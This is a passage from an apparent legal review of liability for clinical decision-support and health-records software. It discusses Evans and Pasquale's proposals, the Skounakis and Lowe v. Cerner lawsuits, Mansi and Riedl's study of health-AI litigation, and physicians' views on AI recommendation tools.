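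Disclosure to physicians would not have helped the patient in the warfarin case, because physicians can check the reasons for a recommendation only when one appears, and the alert was missing. The physician would have had to search the whole table for the entry, which defeats the purpose of using the software. Only someone who tests the table against a reliable list of interactions is likely to find that kind of error.

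Trade secrecy is a bigger obstacle for machine learning. Evans and Pasquale wrote that developers were deeply opposed to sharing their training data with users or regulators, and would at most share summaries, such as the number of patients and their demographics and conditions. A summary can still be useful. A physician treating a child would want to know that a sepsis model was trained only on data from adults, and the developer could disclose this without sharing any patient records.

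Evans and Pasquale proposed using lawsuits to make developers keep their promises about transparency. If a developer says that physicians can review its software's reasoning, that is the intended design, so software that nobody can understand has a manufacturing defect. The patient's lawyer could prove the defect by asking the physician to explain to the jury how the software reached its recommendation.

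This is a clever use of the developer's own claims, but it has two weaknesses. The developer may have avoided FDA regulation by making those claims, in which case the patient loses the best argument that the software is a product. The physician's ability to explain the program is also an unreliable test. A physician may be unable to explain a clear program because of poor training or because months have passed, and a physician who is also being sued by the patient has an interest in blaming the software. Evidence from several physicians who had used the program would be more convincing.

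### Who tests the software, and who pays

Evans and Pasquale suggested that design-defect lawsuits could fill part of the gap left when the FDA does not check software before release, or checks it only lightly. They treated the choice of training data as a design decision. An injured patient could argue that the developer should have used better data if the model was trained on too few patients, or on patients very unlike those who would later depend on it. This approach also avoids asking courts to treat information itself as a defective product, which many are reluctant to do.

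The developer would pay for the better data. If it did without them and someone was injured, a jury would decide whether that had been reasonable, considering the cost, the delay and whether the data were available. This uncertainty is a drawback for a small company, which cannot know in advance how much testing will satisfy a jury. Evans and Pasquale accepted that liability might slow the spread of useful software, but thought the delay could be justified if the software injured people or worsened existing inequalities in care.

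The concern about unequal performance is a good reason not to rely on negligence law alone. Suppose a model does better than unaided physicians for most patients but worse for a group barely included in the training data. If the legal standard is what an unaided physician would do, a patient from that group may have no negligence claim. A design defect claim would let the patient argue that better data could have prevented the injury.

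Testing before release would still not be enough, because each hospital connects the software to its own computer systems. Ridgely and Greenberg considered problems from this process highly likely even when the software worked as promised. They advised hospitals to develop ways to detect and correct these problems, and noted a proposal for local boards to oversee clinical software, modeled on the boards that review research on human subjects. Installing the software already cost millions of dollars, so while a large teaching hospital could probably afford such a board, a small rural one would need help from the developer or other hospitals.

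Hospitals also depend on physicians to report faults, and fear of liability can stop physicians from reporting them. In *It's still 100% on me* (2026), a study of physicians' views on an AI tool, participants wanted to warn colleagues about its shortcomings without taking on legal risk. One physician would avoid the tool's built-in feedback feature for this reason. Adding the developer as a defendant would not remove that fear, since a report could still become evidence against the physician who made it. Lawmakers could reduce the fear by keeping good-faith reports out of malpractice cases.

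Active monitoring would depend less on physicians' reports because it means searching health data for signs of harm instead of waiting for complaints. Parasidis has written about this approach for medical products generally in a 2015 chapter, *The FDA's Public Health Imperative: An Increased Role for Active Post-Market Analysis*. Active monitoring would suit the warfarin case well because an analyst could look for patients who received both drugs without an alert and later bled, even if none of their physicians knew the software had failed. For exempt software, a hospital or developer would have to do this monitoring voluntarily, unless Congress required it or the FDA first brought the software back under its authority.

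## Who has cited the article, and have its proposals been taken up?

The clearest sign of the article's reception is Evans and Pasquale's citation of it on products liability, where they use it to support a proposal. Their main argument does not depend on the article.

*Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools for Healthcare* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025) draws on at least six articles about legal responsibility for medical AI but does not mention Parasidis's. The judges in two lawsuits close to its subject did not cite it either: *Skounakis v. Sotillo* (New Jersey Appellate Division, March 2018) and *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (Fourth Circuit, 2022). The first ruling came too early for the omission to mean much. Both courts let a patient's family pursue a software company, which is roughly what Parasidis favored, but they relied on ordinary state negligence law, so the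 rulings are not evidence of the article's influence.

### A fatal drug combination

Michelle Skounakis was trying to lose weight under the care of Melissa Sotillo, an obstetrician-gynecologist who followed a computer program designed by the company Dr. G's. Skounakis had been taking phendimetrazine, an appetite suppressant, and other drugs. When her weight loss stalled after almost six months, Sotillo prescribed Cytomel, a thyroid hormone. Skounakis died of a blocked coronary artery within fifteen days.

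Skounakis's widower sued the physician and the company. A cardiologist, Bruce Decter, was ready to testify that the two drugs together had caused the death, and that the program fell below the standard of care by including a combination with well-known dangers. The trial court refused to hear Decter's opinion about the program, partly because he was not a software expert. That left the family without an expert, and a second judge dismissed the case.

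The New Jersey Appellate Division reversed and sent the case back for trial without deciding whether the company was liable. The judges reasoned that Decter's complaint was about the medicine, and that a practicing physician can judge whether a drug suits a patient without knowing how the software works. Their opinion is unpublished and binds only the parties.

If other courts reasoned the same way, a developer could not defeat a claim about bad drug advice merely because the patient had no software engineer to testify. Such claims would then be cheaper to bring. The same reasoning would help patients much less in claims about a sepsis predictor. A cardiologist can say from experience that two drugs should not be prescribed together, but not whether the software was right to put a particular patient's risk of sepsis at 40 percent. The patient would need someone who could examine the model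 and its data to answer that.

The appeal left harder questions open. Weiss (2018), in *Malpractice by a Computerized Decision-Support Tool?*, asked whether a "standard of care" can apply to a program, and how a patient can show that the program caused the harm when only a physician could prescribe the drugs. Weiss also wondered about the learned intermediary doctrine. If the program had told Sotillo to consult the drugs' labels, which carried the relevant warnings, the company might argue that it had sent the physician to the right information. That defense seems weak where the program endorsed the combination, because the company would be relying on a label that contradicted the program's advice.

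The labels also matter for transparency, because giving physicians access to the basis of a recommendation protects patients only if physicians use it. Decter faulted Sotillo for not knowing that Cytomel carried a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, about using large doses for weight loss. If Decter was right, the physician could have found a reason to doubt the program on the drug's label but did not look.

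### An order that started too late

The second lawsuit concerned software for entering medical orders. The software did not recommend treatment, so it was not CDS software in the sense relevant to the Cures Act, but hospitals rely on it in a similar way to CDS software.

Michael Taylor, a 25-year-old with sleep apnea, had gallbladder surgery at a Virginia hospital on April 5, 2016. His surgeon, Dr. Booth, wanted a sensor to measure Taylor's blood oxygen continuously and sound an alarm if it fell. Booth entered the order in Cerner's software at 4:34 p.m., choosing "daily" and "once" from two menus. Choosing "once" set the start time to 10 a.m. the next day, a default the hospital had chosen to suit its pharmacy. The order screen still showed 4:34 p.m., and the hospital could not change that display because Cerner had fixed it in the code.

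The correct time did appear on a second screen, where the oxygen order was the last of 30 awaiting Booth's signature. Checking every order in detail required scrolling across several screens, but the software let Booth sign them all without doing so. Taylor therefore spent the night without continuous monitoring. The nurses recorded normal vital signs at 5:01 a.m. but missed the next check, due around 9 a.m. At about 10:30 Booth found Taylor unresponsive. Taylor had stopped breathing properly and was left with brain damage.

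Taylor's grandmother, Ruby Lowe, settled with the hospital and Booth's employer. She sought $50 million from Cerner for negligent design and failure to warn. The trial judge ruled for Cerner without a trial. In November 2022 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, disagreed by two votes to one and sent both claims to trial.

Federal certification did not protect Cerner, though nobody disputed that a federal program had certified its software as having a "safety-enhanced design." Virginia law also lets a patient show that a design fell short of industry standards or of what consumers could reasonably expect. Lowe's experts relied on usability standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and from a nonprofit health technology society. The NIST document sets out steps for validation studies of the screens that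 clinicians use. The certification program had not adopted it, but the majority held that a jury could treat it as a source of Cerner's duty. A developer that ignores a recognized testing standard therefore takes a legal risk even if no regulator enforces that standard.

The warning claim depended largely on a 2009 complaint. A physician at another hospital had reported that Cerner's software overrode the intended start time for a drug, so the patient did not receive it until the next day. Cerner's representatives then made the start time brighter on that hospital's screens. The majority considered this enough to show that Cerner had notice of the danger, although the complaint did not mention an injury. It also held that Cerner had a duty to warn Booth as a user, not just the hospital that had bought the software and chosen the default. A complaint from one hospital can therefore become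 evidence against a developer in a lawsuit involving another, especially if the developer fixed the problem only where someone complained.

Cerner blamed the surgeon, the nurses and the hospital. The majority replied that in Virginia an injury can have several legal causes, and that Lowe only had to show that the software was one of them. To avoid liability on this ground, Cerner would have to prove that someone else's negligence had entirely displaced its own as a cause. This rule is important for CDS software because a clinician almost always stands between the program and the patient, and the clinician's mistake would not automatically excuse the developer.

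Judge Wilkinson, dissenting, thought Lowe was suing Cerner because it could pay. Hospital staff had used the software for six years without mishap, and they had also failed to act on a separate order from Taylor's anesthesiologist for the same monitoring. Wilkinson doubted that they would have followed a correct order from Booth, and worried that such lawsuits would discourage products that could improve care. The anesthesiologist's order is a real difficulty for Lowe, and a jury would have to weigh it. The six years without mishap are less persuasive. Delayed orders often injure nobody, so a hospital could have many of them without noticing, and the 2009 complaint shows that the problem had happened elsewhere.

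The ruling is also relevant to independent review. Booth could have checked the order before signing it, but the majority let a jury decide whether the design made a mistake too easy. A CDS developer could face the same argument if its software technically explains each recommendation but puts the explanation several screens away.

The decision gives Parasidis's position only limited support. It is unpublished and not binding, and the judges did not decide whether the testimony of Lowe's experts was admissible. They treated the software as a product, but Cerner never argued that it wasn't one. In a law firm's commentary, *The product vs. service debate*, Colton (2023) suggested that the point did not come up because Virginia does not recognize strict liability, and thought the opinion implied the same result under strict liability. That is possible, but a developer facing strict liability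 would have strong reason to contest product status, and most American decisions would support the developer.

Colton also advised developers to avoid features such as "approve all," give users clear warnings, and write contracts with the broadest possible indemnification, under which the customer would cover the developer's losses. The first two measures would make software safer, but indemnification would weaken the developer's incentive to fix the software's design.

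### Lawsuits over health AI

The judges did not describe either program as AI. In February 2025, Mansi and Riedl, researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology, searched two databases of lawsuits and one of reported harms to find out how AI tools were harming patients. Mansi screened more than 2,500 entries, mostly by title or short description. They kept 31 from the United States that involved patient care and affected a task physicians normally perform, including 12 about lawsuits and 19 about reported harms.

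Eleven of the 12 lawsuit entries concerned clinical decisions, but in all 11 someone other than the patient's physicians used the tool. State agencies had used algorithms to cut disability benefits, including hours of care at home. Insurers had allegedly used them to refuse payment for treatment that patients' physicians considered necessary. The remaining entry concerned patient data that the University of Chicago shared with Google. Mansi and Riedl found no claim against a physician over a decision made with an AI tool.

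At least two lawsuits appear twice because both databases listed them, so the 12 entries cover at most ten cases. Mansi and Riedl did not intend their collection to be exhaustive or representative, and it includes neither *Skounakis* nor *Lowe*. The absence of claims against physicians therefore does not show that patients rarely sue over software their physicians use. It does suggest that many of the prominent disputes about health AI lie outside the subject of Parasidis's article. For example, an insurer's tool for denying claims does not advise clinicians, and explaining its reasoning to them would not help much if the insurer could still refuse to pay.

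Mansi and Riedl wanted the law to spread responsibility among everyone who shapes how an AI tool affects patients, including its developers and hospital administrators. Their proposal resembles the case for adding developers as defendants, but they drew the idea from other legal scholars. They also wanted developers to design explanations that patients' lawyers could use. Such explanations would help a family like Taylor's, which needed 32,000 pages of discovery and seven experts to get as far as it did.

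### What physicians can see, and what they want to see

Companies largely withdrew poorly performing tools for physicians after users complained, according to Mansi and Riedl. Complaints work best for faults that users can see, such as false alarms. One reported harm in their collection involved a large electronic records company's sepsis predictor, which missed about 63 percent of cases. Nurses can easily overlook a missed case because no alarm sounds, so hospitals need test results as well as complaints.

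The federal program that had certified Cerner's software later addressed this problem through disclosure. A rule published in January 2024 required developers of certified health records, starting in 2025, to give users standard information about the predictive tools they supplied, including each tool's purpose, the data used to build it, and how well it performed in testing. This is close to the summaries that Evans and Pasquale thought developers might accept, since it does not require them to hand over patient records. But the rule sets no minimum accuracy, and a developer can state that information about outside testing is unavailable. In December 2025 the responsible office proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider effort to cut regulation, but it must issue a final rule to end them.

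Physicians may want something different from a description of the model. For the 2026 study *It's still 100% on me*, researchers interviewed 19 American physicians, nine in a first round and ten in a second, about an imaginary AI tool that recommended drugs and doses. They asked the physicians to think aloud about how they would use a static mock-up of a health record screen, which they revised between rounds. The researchers found participants through online messages, their own networks and referrals from other participants, so the group may not be typical. What physicians say about a mock-up may also differ from what they would do on a busy ward.

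All the participants wanted to compare the tool's advice with sources they already trusted, such as professional guidelines and published trials. All but one said they would form their own view and check the guidelines before looking at the recommendation. Several also wanted to see their hospital's own policies on the screen, because following those policies could protect them if a patient sued. One physician had testified in a malpractice case in which a colleague took another provider's advice, departed from the guidelines, and was liable for the patient's injury. The physician expected a court to treat advice from an AI tool the same way.

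The physicians were also unsure whether the AI tool would record that they had opened an explanation, and how a court would interpret that record. They were used to warnings in health records that make them click to confirm they have reviewed a drug's risks, and that record the click. Some said the uncertainty would lead them to avoid the tool's information altogether. That is a problem for any rule that relies on independent review, because a physician who is afraid to open an explanation will not find a mistake in it. Developers could reduce the uncertainty by telling physicians what the tool records and who can see it, although only courts or lawmakers can settle how much those records count in a malpractice case.
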